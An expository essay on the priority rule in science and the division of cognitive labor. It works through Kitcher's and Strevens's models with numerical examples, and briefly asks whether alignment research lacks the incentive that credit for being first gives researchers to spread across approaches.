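# The priority rule and the division of cognitive labor: does credit for being first keep researchers from crowding onto one approach, and does alignment research lack that incentive?

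## Credit for being first, and the problem of everyone choosing the same approach

The priority rule is the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever made it first, with little or none for those who come later. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked whether such rewards might benefit a field by giving researchers a selfish reason to try different things. The division of cognitive labor is how a field's researchers distribute themselves across rival approaches to the same problem. Philosophers and economists have since built a few models to study Kitcher's question, with conflicting results. In some models, competition for credit spreads researchers out, while in others it produces herding, which means that many more researchers work on one approach than would be best for the field.

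Alignment researchers work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They often share credit widely, publish informally and choose projects for their expected effect on AI safety, so they may lack whatever incentive the race to be first gives researchers in other fields to try different approaches.

### What the priority rule rewards

The sociologist Robert K. Merton made the priority rule a subject of study in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, which set out to explain why scientists quarrel so fiercely over who was first. He attributed this to the norms of the profession rather than to vanity, partly because the quarrels drew in people otherwise known for their modesty, and partly because friends and compatriots with nothing of their own at stake often did the fighting. Scientists prize originality above almost everything else and reward it with recognition.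 Once a discoverer publishes, anyone may use the result for free, and she keeps only the acknowledgment that she found it, which she loses if she loses a priority dispute.

Newton and Leibniz fought over who invented the calculus first. Felipe Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, lists more recent disputes: Montagnier against Gallo over the discovery of HIV (which became a political affair), Lauterbur against Damadian over magnetic resonance imaging, and MIT against Berkeley over the gene-editing technique CRISPR. In his modern statement of the priority rule, which adds some detail to Merton's, the reward is chiefly the esteem of other scientists, and money follows from it. The reward comes as prizes, promotions, or a name attached to the discovery, as with Parkinson's disease. Since the twentieth century, researchers have claimed priority by publishing in peer-reviewed journals,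 and more prestigious journals bring more credit. Romero also notes that credit in practice depends on perceived priority, so a scientist who publicizes a discovery well can get the credit even if a less noticed colleague made it earlier.

A dispute over priority needs at least two people with a plausible claim to the same discovery, and such cases are common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently of one another. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, called them multiples. In a passage that *Merton's sociology of science* (2009) reproduces, he says that thousands are on record and argues that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The idea of multiples also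 occurred to many people. Merton (1963) remarked that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed them out over a century and a half.

Multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one group, show that researchers gather on the same problems. They are weaker evidence of crowding onto one approach than they seem, because two groups may reach the same result by quite different approaches, and in that case the field was not relying on a single approach.

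### The chemists of 1787

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry, in which burning bodies combine with oxygen, had replaced that theory. The balance of evidence shifted at some point in between, and Kitcher imagines the moment. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's chemistry as soon as they hear the result.

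The field as a whole chose badly twice in one day, though no individual in this story made a mistake. Each time, every chemist went to work on a theory with a 49 percent chance of being wrong. A ruler who could assign chemists to theories would have kept some on each, and would have welcomed a few who were slow to see which theory the evidence favored. Joseph Priestley, for example, probably defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable, and Kitcher thinks chemistry was no worse off for it. Similarly, Alexander du Toit and a handful of other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, even though geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents.

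The story requires only that the chemists agree on which theory is ahead, not that anyone measure the evidence to two decimal places, and a field may want a minority on the weaker theory even when the gap is wide. A better objection is that every chemist could believe the likelier theory while some of them worked on the other. Kitcher replies that this only moves the puzzle. Someone who wants to reach the truth herself, and takes no account of her colleagues, has no reason to spend her career on a theory she thinks is probably false. She has a reason only once she considers how many people already work on the likelier one. That seems right, and it means any solution has to make researchers respond to how many people are working on each theory as well as to the evidence.

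Thomas Kuhn, whom Kitcher credits with posing the problem, gave a different answer in a 1977 essay, "Objectivity, Value Judgment and Theory Choice." He argued that scientists share standards such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, so some take up a new theory early while others hold out, which spreads the community's risk without anyone intending it. This explains some variety but gives no reason to expect the right amount, and it doesn't explain any variety in the cases that interested Kitcher most, where everyone agrees on which theory is ahead.

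One of two older treatments of how research effort should be distributed is a mathematical paper that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published in 1879. As Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains, Peirce proposed dividing a fixed budget among problems so that a little more spending would yield the same benefit on each. Philosophers barely noticed the paper for about a century. In its last paragraph, Peirce restricts the theory to people who are after the truth and says that for those seeking personal distinction, "the economics of the problem are entirely different."

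In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued against central planning by comparing scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next step that a newly placed piece makes possible. He thought that if one person directed the work, the group could do no better than that person could alone. But in his comparison each helper watches a particular section of the puzzle, which assumes that the helpers have already spread out. Kitcher's example of the chemists gives reason to doubt that they would.

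### Two ways to form a crowd

The chemists crowd together because each independently picks the most promising approach. People can also crowd together by copying each other, which calls for different remedies.

Economists call the copying kind an information cascade; Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992. Suppose researchers choose one after another between approaches A and B, which look equally good at first, though exactly one will work. Each researcher has a private hint, such as a pilot result, that is right two times in three. Each can see what earlier people chose but not what hints they had. Ana's hint favors A, so she picks A. Ben's hint also favors A, so he does the same. Had his hint favored B, the evidence would have been tied, and he would have followed his own hint. Carla's hint favors B, but she can infer from the earlier choices that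 Ana and Ben both had hints for A. Two hints outweigh one, so she picks A. She would also have picked A if her hint had favored it, so David learns nothing from her choice. He reasons as she did, and so does everyone after him. One time in nine, Ana's and Ben's hints are both wrong, and everyone picks the approach that fails, although about two-thirds of them have hints against it.

The chemists share all the evidence, and each weighs it correctly without looking at what the others choose, so no cascade forms among them. Making everyone publish their pilot results would break up a cascade, but it wouldn't help the chemists. Researchers who had been copying each other might even go on crowding onto one approach, now by independent judgment, since people who have all seen the same hundred pilot results will mostly agree on which approach is better.

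A reward that shrinks as more people choose an approach could discourage researchers from crowding onto it. The priority rule has roughly this effect. The prize stays the same size, but if ten people pursue it by the same approach and each is equally likely to get there first, each person's chance of winning is a tenth of the approach's chance of success.

In the chemistry example, a hundred chemists each back a theory, and those who backed the right one share the fame equally. If all of them back Lavoisier, whose theory has a 51% chance of being right, each can expect 0.51% of the fame. A lone defender of phlogiston, which has a 49% chance, can expect 49% of it, so someone will want to switch.

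Given the two earlier choices and her own hint for B, Carla puts the chance that A works at two-thirds. If she joins A, she must split the credit three ways, so she can expect two-ninths of it. At B she would have a one-third chance of getting all the credit, so she picks B. If her hint had been for A, she would have put A's chance at eight-ninths and picked A, because a third of that is still well above the one-ninth she could expect from B. The two earlier choices are still evidence for A, but they also give her a reason to avoid it, since she would have to share the credit. Her choice now depends on her hint, so David can infer her hint from her choice.

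The arithmetic assumes that Carla counts only the people already at work, and that sharing an approach with others reduces her credit. The second assumption can fail when credit is diffuse, meaning that recognition is spread over many contributors or tied to taking part in a topic, with no clear reward for being first. A busy topic may then bring a newcomer more readers and more acknowledgment than an empty one, and so give her an incentive to join it.

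### What a researcher adds and what a researcher gets

An incentive to leave a crowded approach can also be too weak or too strong, and judging this requires knowing how much one more researcher helps. Kitcher uses a return function, which gives an approach's chance of success for a given number of people working on it. The marginal contribution is how much one more researcher raises that chance. The average share is that chance divided by the number of people working on the approach, which is each person's chance of winning the credit.

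Here are invented return functions for a field of six researchers with two approaches, A and B. All figures are percentages.

| People on the approach | A: chance of success | A: added by the last person | A: average share | B: chance of success | B: added by the last person | B: average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 42 | 12 | 21 | 21 | 6 | 10.5 |
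| 3 | 50 | 8 | 16.7 | 25 | 4 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 55 | 5 | 13.8 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 3 | 11.6 | 29 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 60 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose approach A is twice as likely to succeed as approach B, however many researchers work on each, and that at most one of the two can work. The field's chance of success is then the sum of their chances. If all six researchers choose A, that chance is 60 percent.

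The best split gives the field its highest chance of success. Because each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before, we can find this split by placing the six people one at a time wherever they add most, which is Peirce's rule applied to whole people. That puts four on A and two on B, for a total chance of 76 percent.

If the six researchers choose for themselves and care only about credit, they won't all stay on A. With everyone on A, each has a 10 percent chance of the prize, and the first to switch to B raises theirs to 15 percent. No one else then switches, because those still on A have 11.6 percent each and a second person on B would have only 10.5 percent. Five on A and one on B is therefore a credit equilibrium, a distribution at which no researcher can raise their expected credit by switching approach. The field's chance of success is then 73 percent, so competition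 for credit recovers 13 of the 16 percentage points lost when everyone picked the best bet.

Moving one more person from A to B would recover the last 3 points, because A would lose 3 and B would gain 6, but that person would be worse off. Each researcher on a shared approach gets a larger chance at the prize than they add to the chance of success, because some of their chance comes from successes that their colleagues would have had without them. This surplus is 8.6 points for the fifth person on A and would be 4.5 for a second person on B. Because the surplus is larger on A, the more promising approach, one researcher too many stays there.

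## 1990: Kitcher's model of scientists who want the prize

Kitcher builds his model around a fable. Many chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule, which he calls VIM, and they have two methods. Method 1 is X-ray crystallography, in which a chemist photographs the pattern X-rays make as they scatter off the substance and uses it to rule out ways the atoms might bond. Method 2 is guesswork with a toy construction kit. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with method 1. The chemists are all rational, so they all use it, and they are "still working on the problem" because only method 2 would have given them the answer.

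The molecule stands for DNA, which Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, call the motivating case. James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure by building models, but they relied on X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin's work. Kitcher's model leaves out this kind of help between people using different methods.

### Two methods and a hundred chemists

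Suppose N chemists work on the molecule, n of them by method 1 and the other N − n by method 2. Each method has its own return function, which is zero when nobody uses the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling, P, which is the chance that the method works at all, however many people try it. (The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that the chance can also fall as people join, as when a crowd of observers disturbs the animals it came to watch.)

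Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. He assumes, as in the six-person example, that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances of success can be added.

His first return function is P(1 − e^(−kn)), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises as people join. If k is 0.05, each new person closes about 5 percent of the gap between that chance and its maximum. The gap keeps shrinking, so each person adds less than the one before.

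This example uses Kitcher's formulas with invented numbers. There are a hundred chemists, k is 0.05, and the ceiling is 0.5 for method 1 and 0.3 for method 2. If all hundred use method 1, their chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−5)), or 0.497, which is almost the ceiling. The hundredth chemist adds only 0.00017 to that chance, but would add 0.0146, about 85 times as much, by working alone on method 2.

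The best split follows from Peirce's rule. One more person adds roughly kP1e^(−kn) to method 1, or kP2e^(−k(N−n)) to method 2. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln P1 − ln P2) / 2k

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here that is (5 − 0.693 + 1.204) / 0.1, or 55.1, so 55 chemists belong on method 1 and 45 on method 2. Their chances are 0.468 and 0.268, which add up to 0.736.

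That split is much more even than you might expect from the ceilings. The formula puts half the field on each method, then shifts (ln P1 − ln P2) / 2k people toward the method with the higher ceiling, about five in this case. The shift doesn't grow with the size of the field. If method 1's ceiling were ten times method 2's, the shift would still be only 23 of the hundred people.

A field can be too small to divide, though. Dividing it helps only if ln P1 − ln P2 is less than kN. With ten chemists, the difference is 0.51 and kN is only 0.5, so all ten should use method 1. Division is more likely to help when the field is large, the methods respond quickly to labor, or the methods are similarly promising.

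Kitcher concedes that ruling out success by both methods is a real restriction, but says that dropping it would only lengthen the algebra. He is right in this example. If the methods succeeded or failed independently, the best split would be 58 and 42 instead of 55 and 45. The field's chance of success would fall to 0.611, because some successes would be duplicates, but it would still be well above 0.497.

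### Chemists who want the truth

Kitcher considers several ways a high-minded chemist might choose between the two methods, and all of them lead chemists to crowd onto one. If each chemist judges the methods on their merits alone, like the chemists of 1787, all N choose method 1 and nobody chooses method 2, which Kitcher writes as (N, 0).

Or she might want the best chance of using a method that yields the answer. If she doesn't know what her colleagues have chosen, she compares one person's chance of success working alone, 0.024 by method 1 and 0.015 by method 2, and picks method 1. Knowing their choices makes things worse, because it gives her a reason to join the larger group. With 99 people already on method 1, joining them gives her a 0.497 chance that her method succeeds, while working alone on method 2 gives her 0.015. The same rule could keep everyone on the worse method. If all hundred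 had started on method 2, each would have a 0.298 chance that their method succeeds, and anyone who left for method 1 would have a 0.024 chance.

Kitcher thinks that defining a rational chemist as one who chooses whatever gives the field its best chance would remove the problem but quietly adopt a different ideal, which he prefers to state openly. He distinguishes a scientist's personal intention, that she herself should reach the truth, from her impersonal intention, that the community of past, present and future scientists should reach it. Altruistically rational scientists are prepared to pursue a theory they regard as inferior when doing so serves the impersonal intentions that they and their colleagues have. In the footnote that defines them, Kitcher remarks that this ideal is even more "bloodless" than the picture of scientific rationality that historians and sociologists had already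 attacked.

A hundred altruistically rational chemists who knew the return functions would split 55 to 45. The 45 would accept a 0.268 chance of being on the successful method, even though joining the others would give them a 0.468 chance. Researchers with mission motivation, who choose work for its expected effect on a shared goal such as making AI safe, have a similar motive, though they may not know where they are needed.

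### Chemists who want the prize

In a neighboring country the chemists are "ruthless egoists." They work on VIM because whoever finds its structure will win a coveted prize, and each person's chance of it is the average share on their method. Kitcher compares this to holding one ticket in a lottery. A chemist on method 1 will therefore switch if

p2(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p1(n) / n

where p1 and p2 are the return functions. The left side is the average share on method 2 once she has joined it, and the right side is the average share where she is now.

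A truth-seeker who knew what her colleagues were doing would make almost the same comparison. The only difference is that the prize-seeker divides each method's chance of success by the number of people working on it. With this return function, each additional person therefore makes a method more attractive to the truth-seeker but less attractive to the prize-seeker.

If all hundred chemists again start on method 1, each has a 0.0050 chance of the prize, and the first to leave for method 2 has 0.0146, almost three times as much. As others follow, the average chance falls on method 2 and rises on method 1, and the movement stops with 66 chemists on method 1 and 34 on method 2. Switching would then lower a method 1 chemist's chance from 0.00730 to 0.00708, and a method 2 chemist's from 0.00721 to 0.00720. This division is a credit equilibrium, and chemists who move one at a time will reach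 it from any starting point.

| | On method 1 | On method 2 | Average share, method 1 | Average share, method 2 | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the best bet | 100 | 0 | 0.0050 | none | 0.497 |
| Credit equilibrium | 66 | 34 | 0.0073 | 0.0072 | 0.727 |
| Best split | 55 | 45 | 0.0085 | 0.0060 | 0.736 |

If everyone starts on one method, moving to the best split would raise the field's chance of success by 0.240, and the egoists achieve 0.230 of that gain without caring about the field. They go no further because, at a split of 55 and 45, a chemist on method 2 could raise her chance of the prize by a third or more by joining the larger group.

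Kitcher took the idea of looking for an equilibrium from biology, particularly from R. A. Fisher's account of why animals tend to produce equal numbers of sons and daughters. When one sex is scarce, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce that sex have an advantage until it is no longer scarce.

Kitcher approximates the equilibrium by dividing people in proportion to the ceilings, which puts P1N / (P1 + P2) of them on method 1. Here that gives 62.5, while the true figure is 66. The approximation works well only when both methods attract enough people to come close to their ceilings. If k were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the equilibrium would be 63 and 37, close to the approximation.

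Kitcher claims only that under some conditions egoists do better than truth-seekers, and that under some they come very close to the best split. In a field of 23 chemists, with k and the ceilings as before, the best split puts six people on method 2, but prize-seekers put nobody there, because a lone worker would have a 0.0146 chance of winning the prize and everyone in the crowd still has a 0.0149 chance. Truth-seekers would also put nobody on method 2, so competition for the prize doesn't improve the split in a field of that size.

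In *Caveat Emptor*, D. Wade Hands (1997) objected to the idea that ambition might serve science better than purity. He recognized it as Adam Smith's invisible hand, the argument that self-interested people can produce a good result that none of them intended. He warned philosophers that economists treat society as a sum of individuals, whereas knowledge is supposed to be different in kind from the beliefs of individual scientists. His objection doesn't weaken the fable much, because the field's goal there is only for somebody to find a structure that everyone will recognize as correct.

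But the recognition is itself a generous assumption. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, point to the many published findings that other laboratories have failed to replicate, and blame the same rewards that are supposed to make ambition useful. Where referees and rivals check results badly, someone who wants only credit has reason to cut corners. They conclude that science needs a significant proportion of people who care about the truth, if only to set and maintain the rules by which everyone else earns credit. Kitcher's point about distribution still stands, because ambition may lead chemists to method 2 even if it doesn't guarantee that the results they report are reliable.

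### Methods that need a critical mass

With the first return function, the first person on a method is the one who adds most. Often that isn't realistic, since a new method may need several people before it gets anywhere. Kitcher therefore tries a second function, modeled on the way populations grow, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again:

P(3n² − 2n³/kN) / (kN)² for n up to kN, and P from there on.

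The letter k now stands for the fraction of the field that a method needs to reach its ceiling. With a hundred chemists and k = 0.3, a method needs thirty. One person gets it to a third of one percent of its ceiling, and fifteen get it halfway.

With the ceilings still at 0.5 and 0.3, any split that puts at least thirty chemists on each method is now a best split, and gives the field a 0.8 chance of success. If each method needed sixty chemists to reach its ceiling, the best split would be 53 and 47, with both methods below their ceilings. If each needed the entire field or more (k = 1 or more), the best choice would be to put everyone on method 1.

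For prize-seekers with k = 0.3 there is an equilibrium at 63 and 37. Both methods have their thirty, so the egoists reach the full 0.8, which is better than they managed with the first function. The trouble is getting there. In a crowd of a hundred on method 1, each chemist has a 0.005 chance of the prize. A lone deserter would have 0.001. So nobody leaves and the field stays at 0.5, although at 63 and 37 every one of them would have a chance of nearly 0.008. They would be stuck on method 2 as well if they had started there, with 0.003 each against 0.0016 for a deserter. (An altruistically rational chemist would leave the crowd on method 1, since 99 people do as well there as a hundred and even 0.001 is a gain for the field.)

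A scientist gains by leaving the crowd only if enough others leave too. If five people move to method 2 together, each has a 0.0044 chance of winning the prize, which is still less than they had in the crowd. If six move, each has a 0.0052 chance, which is more than they had. Kitcher's example of such a team is a laboratory, which he describes as a fiefdom where the graduate students switch methods when the chief decides to. He concludes that some local autocracy can make a field more flexible.

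The chief's authority still matters after the six have moved, because any of them could raise her chance of the prize from 0.0052 to 0.00526 by going back. But anyone still in the crowd can raise hers from 0.0053 to 0.0059 by joining the six. After one person does, nobody wants to go back, and the group grows to 37 without the chief's help. A grant that committed six people to method 2 for a few years would work just as well as an autocrat.

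Kitcher adds that large communities are most likely to get stuck, a result that comes from how he wrote the formula. Because k is a fraction of the field, a method in a field ten times as large needs ten times as many people. With k = 0.3, a lone deserter gains in a field of seventeen chemists and loses in a field of eighteen. That scaling may suit cases in which big fields take on big problems. But if a method needs thirty people regardless of the field's size, the deserter's chance stays at 0.001 while the crowd's average share falls as the crowd grows. Beyond about 510 chemists, a lone deserter then gains by leaving, so large fields become less likely to get stuck.

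The size of the prize might also depend on how many people use a method. De Langhe and Greiff (2010) object in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* that Kitcher takes that size as given. Researchers who share standards about which problems matter compete with one another, but they also all benefit from recruits, because solving a problem that more people care about brings more recognition and funding. So when groups have different standards, the bigger group attracts researchers. In the chemists' example, suppose the prize for success by a method grew in direct proportion to the number of people using it. That number would cancel out of the average share, so egoists would compare only p1 with p2, like the truth-seeker who wanted company, and the field would crowd onto one method.

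The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf raised a similar worry in 1999 with a model in which a theory's value grows as scientists adopt it. According to *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), a field in their model tends to lock into one theory, possibly an inferior one, so the diversity that Kitcher found at a single moment may not last.

### Back to phlogiston

Kitcher began with rival theories and switched to methods because the algebra was easier. When he returns to theories, he has to account for uncertainty about whether a theory will overcome its present difficulties and, if it does, whether it is true. He simplifies heavily, assuming that exactly one of two theories is true, that everyone agrees on their probabilities q1 and q2, and that q1 is only slightly larger. He then imagines a later "time of reckoning" when one can add up what the field has gained.

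The field gains u1 if everyone has worked on the true theory and loses u1 if everyone has worked on the false one. If the field divided itself, it may have reached what Kitcher calls a conclusive state, in which one theory has overcome its anomalies (the findings it could not explain) and the other has had a fair chance and failed. The gain is then u2, which is positive but less than u1. If the dispute is still open, the gain is zero. Kitcher makes the "very optimistic" assumption that a false theory never overcomes all its anomalies, so the field cannot settle on the wrong one.

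Putting everyone on the likelier theory is therefore worth (q1 − q2)u1 on average. Suppose each theory can instead have all the people it needs, and let p be the chance that a true theory then overcomes its difficulties in time. Dividing is worth pu2, so the field should divide whenever

pu2 > (q1 − q2)u1.

For the chemists of 1787, at 0.51 and 0.49, the right side is only 0.02u1. They should divide even if a true theory had a one in ten chance of overcoming its anomalies by the time of reckoning and settling the dispute this way were worth a quarter of u1. At 0.8 and 0.2, the right side is 0.6u1, and dividing is worthwhile only if p and u2 are both fairly high. The inequality is therefore a good argument for splitting a nearly undecided field, but a weaker one in the case of du Toit and continental drift.

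In this version, the scientists want fame instead of a prize. Each wants later generations to single them out as an early champion of the winning theory. If the field is already divided when they start competing, they divide in proportion to how likely each theory is, with q1N / (q1 + q2) people on the likelier one. A hundred chemists would split 51 to 49. No split would be better, as long as 49 people are enough to give the less likely theory its full chance.

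### Whether anyone knows the probabilities

Kitcher acknowledges that real chemists don't know their return functions, but replies that philosophers of science make the same idealization whenever they assign a theory a probability on the evidence. Scientists do have a rough sense that too many people are using one method, or that another won't succeed unless enough people work on it, and his numbers stand in for those judgments.

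The reply is fair about the direction of movement, since anyone can see that a hundred people are chasing one prize. But how far they move depends on their estimates of each method. If the hundred chemists of the first example all put method 2's ceiling at 0.2, when it is really 0.3, they settle with 79 on method 1 and 21 on method 2, and their true chance of success is 0.685 instead of 0.727. If they all put it at 0.1, a lone worker on method 2 expects a slightly smaller chance at the prize than a member of the crowd, so no one leaves method 1. A shared underestimate of the less popular method can thus cancel the whole benefit of competing for the prize.

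In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015), Marco Viola quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who observed that scientists often disagree about which method is likeliest to work. Enough disagreement would spread them across methods even if they all cared only about the truth. Viola adds that they might instead agree and be wrong, in which case something other than their judgment of the evidence has to keep a few of them on the better method.

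The model also requires each chemist to know how many people are using each method. Muldoon and Weisberg think this was roughly true of the small circle working on DNA but doubt that it is true of most fields. They then simulated researchers who know about only some of their colleagues' work.

Kitcher's model leaves out the retraining that real chemists need when they switch methods. Viola argues that a field should therefore worry more about how it trains and hires new researchers than about persuading established ones to switch. The first few chemists to switch gain a lot and the last gain very little, so even a modest burden would stop the switching early. In the first example, if chemists switched only when it raised their chance of the prize by at least a fifth, the switching would stop with 72 on the crowded method and 28 on the other, and the chance of success would be 0.712.

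Kitcher thought that motives other than credit could also keep people off the most popular method, such as stubbornness, the years someone has already spent on another method, or loyalty to a country or a political cause. He did not think his model justified science's existing rewards. People with quite different aims had proposed them for a profession that worked in very different circumstances, and he thought it would be "highly surprising" if they were the best possible.

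## 2003 to 2013: Strevens on why the winner takes all, and how herding can still happen

In Kitcher's example only one method can work, so he didn't have to say what a group of chemists would get for coming second. In real research several methods often work, and a team that makes a discovery a month after its rivals gets little or no credit, even if it worked just as hard and just as well. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens set out to explain why.

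In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) quote Strevens's definition of the priority rule, under which researchers get no reward for effort or talent unless they make a discovery first. The rule can seem wasteful at first, because a planner who wants able people to work hard might prefer to reward ability and effort, and the loser of a close race has shown both.

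Strevens answers that rewards also steer people toward different research programs (groups of scientists each pursuing one approach), so the best reward scheme is the one that distributes researchers in the way that most benefits society. He argues that the priority rule does this especially well where a second success adds little, which he thinks is typical of science. For example, once one group has worked out the structure of DNA, society gains almost nothing when another group does too.

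### Marge and Priority

Strevens compares the priority rule, which he calls Priority as a reward scheme, with an imaginary scheme called Marge. Under Marge, researchers earn in proportion to their marginal contribution, so someone who raises her program's chance of success by two percentage points earns twice as much as someone who raises it by one. Under Priority, the first program to succeed takes the whole prize, and its members divide it according to what each contributed. If they are equally able, each can expect the average share.

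In the earlier example, a hundred chemists choose between method 1, with a ceiling of 0.5, and method 2, with a ceiling of 0.3. Under Marge, they move to whichever method they would add more to, which leads to the best split, 55 on method 1 and 45 on method 2. Under Priority, they stop at the credit equilibrium of 66 and 34, which is slightly worse for the field.

The Marge scheme can even lead most researchers to choose the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated it with two projects that differed only in difficulty. When there were few researchers, all of them chose the easier project. With more researchers, a minority chose the harder one, and with more still, a majority did. The easier project soon had nearly all the people it could use, so additional researchers could contribute more by joining the harder one.

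Priority, by contrast, draws extra people to the stronger program. In the example so far, that is a fault, and economists have found the same fault in their models of research races. Strevens argues that it becomes an advantage in the conditions where science usually operates.

### When a second success is worth nothing

Strevens considers cases in which both methods can succeed, but the second success brings no benefit. (If society valued both successes in full, as it would a new vaccine and a new battery, their benefits would add up and Marge would still give the best split.) Suppose the methods succeed or fail independently, with chances s1 and s2. The chance that at least one succeeds is

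s1 + s2 − s1s2

where the last term keeps double successes from counting twice.

A chemist's work on method 1 makes a difference only if method 2 fails, so its value to the field is her marginal contribution multiplied by (1 − s2), and for work on method 2 the multiplier is (1 − s1). At a split of 55 and 45, the marginal contributions are about equal, but method 2 has a 0.73 chance of failing and method 1 only a 0.53 chance. The next chemist is therefore worth over a third more on method 1. Marge rewards people only for what they add to their own method's chance of success, so it leaves too many of them on the weaker method.

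Priority takes account of it indirectly. Chemists whose method succeeds get nothing if the other method got there first, and that happens more often to those on the weaker method. If each method is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, each of the n chemists on method 1 can expect

s1(1 − s2/2) / n

of the prize, and each of the N − n chemists on method 2 can expect s2(1 − s1/2) / (N − n).

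The table shows this calculation for the original ceilings and for much higher ones in the same ratio. It also includes a scheme more generous than Priority, in which every group that succeeds gets a full prize to share, even if it comes second.

| | On method 1, ceilings 0.5 and 0.3 | Field's chance of success | On method 1, ceilings 0.95 and 0.57 | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
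| Everyone on the best bet | 100 | 0.497 | 100 | 0.944 |
| Marge | 55 | 0.611 | 55 | 0.946 |
| A prize for every success | 66 | 0.609 | 66 | 0.955 |
| Priority | 71 | 0.604 | 80 | 0.957 |
| Best split | 58 | 0.611 | 77 | 0.957 |

With the original ceilings, Marge still does better than Priority even though a second success is worthless, because the two methods don't both succeed often enough for that to matter much. With the higher ceilings, method 1 will very probably work, and most successes by method 2 would be redundant. The field then needs 77 people on method 1, and Priority, with 80, comes much closer to that than Marge. So Strevens's conclusion requires both that a second success be worthless and that the stronger program be likely to succeed.

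Rubin and Schneider use an example that favors him in this respect. Their return functions are n/(n + 10) for the stronger program and m/(m + 50) for the weaker, where n and m are the numbers of people working on each, so either program would almost surely succeed with enough people. The best split of a hundred scientists puts 70 on the stronger program and 30 on the weaker, which gives the field a 0.922 chance of success. Under Marge, only 39 would work on the stronger program, and the chance would be 0.908, slightly lower than if everyone worked on it. Under Priority, 90 would work on it, and the chance would be 0.917.

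But a prize for every success would put 70 people on the stronger program. Giving the runner-up nothing moves 20 more people there than the field needs. This helps a little in the table's second case and hurts a little in the first. These examples give Strevens a fair case for Priority over Marge, but a much weaker one for the winner taking all, which is the feature he set out to explain.

Strevens claims only a rough match between Priority and the best split. As Rubin and Schneider report, he also argues that Priority shifts people in the right direction when circumstances change, for instance when the programs' successes become more closely correlated. If two methods tend to succeed or fail together, the weaker one is less useful as a backup, and its people come second more often, so they have a reason to leave. He makes the same argument about speed. If method 1 finished first in two of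 every three cases where both methods succeeded, Priority would put 77 people on it instead of 71, with the original ceilings. That is an improvement only if an early discovery is worth more than a late one. If only eventual success matters, the best split is still 58 and 42.

Priority is easier to apply than Marge, an advantage the arithmetic doesn't include. People can usually find out who published first, but nobody can measure how much the fifty-sixth chemist added to a method's chance of success. A version of Marge that paid people for what they added to the whole field's chance would always produce the best split, but whoever ran it would need even more information.

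### Whether the winner contributes everything

Strevens also explains how a well-suited rule could exist without anyone designing it. He regards Priority as part of society's "grand reward scheme," which rewards people in proportion to the good they do. The runner-up gets nothing because a second discovery does no good. He thinks this is plainly fair, and if most people agree, they might follow the rule without having thought about the division of cognitive labor.

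Strevens returned to this explanation in *Economic Approaches to Understanding Scientific Norms* (2012), where he set it beside Max Albert's explanation of why scientists keep to high methodological standards. Romero objects that the assumption behind it, which Strevens calls "winner-contributes-all," holds only if others could reproduce the winner's result. Many results can't be reproduced. In a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, about 39 percent of the findings held up. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers in early-stage cancer research and succeeded with 11 percent. Other researchers cited the findings that failed to replicate about as often as those that did replicate.

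When results are that unreliable, a second group that independently reaches the same result does contribute something, because it gives others a reason to believe it. The priority rule gives no credit for that. The objection matters more for an experiment on human memory than for Kitcher's molecule, whose correct structure everyone would recognize.

A second success can also be useful in its own right. In a note to *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens gives the example of two cures for the same disease that help overlapping groups of patients. Together they do more good than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate benefits. Suppose the second cure is worth half as much as the first, and the ceilings are 0.95 and 0.57. The best split then has 58 people on the stronger method. If the second cure earned no credit, Priority would still put 80 there and Marge would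 put 55, so Marge would do better. In practice, the discoverers of a second cure that helps new patients would probably get some credit, which would draw some people back to the weaker method.

### Biased judgments and the brake on them

In his 2013 paper, Strevens studies how credit for being first can fail to put researchers where they are needed. The paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology* on herding among economists. After the financial crisis, many critics blamed incentives in the profession for a shortage of rival ideas. *Methodology, Systemic Risk, and the Economics Profession*, a summary by the issue's funder, the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes the worry as being about "dominant" theories, whose supporters develop and defend them largely without reference to the alternatives.

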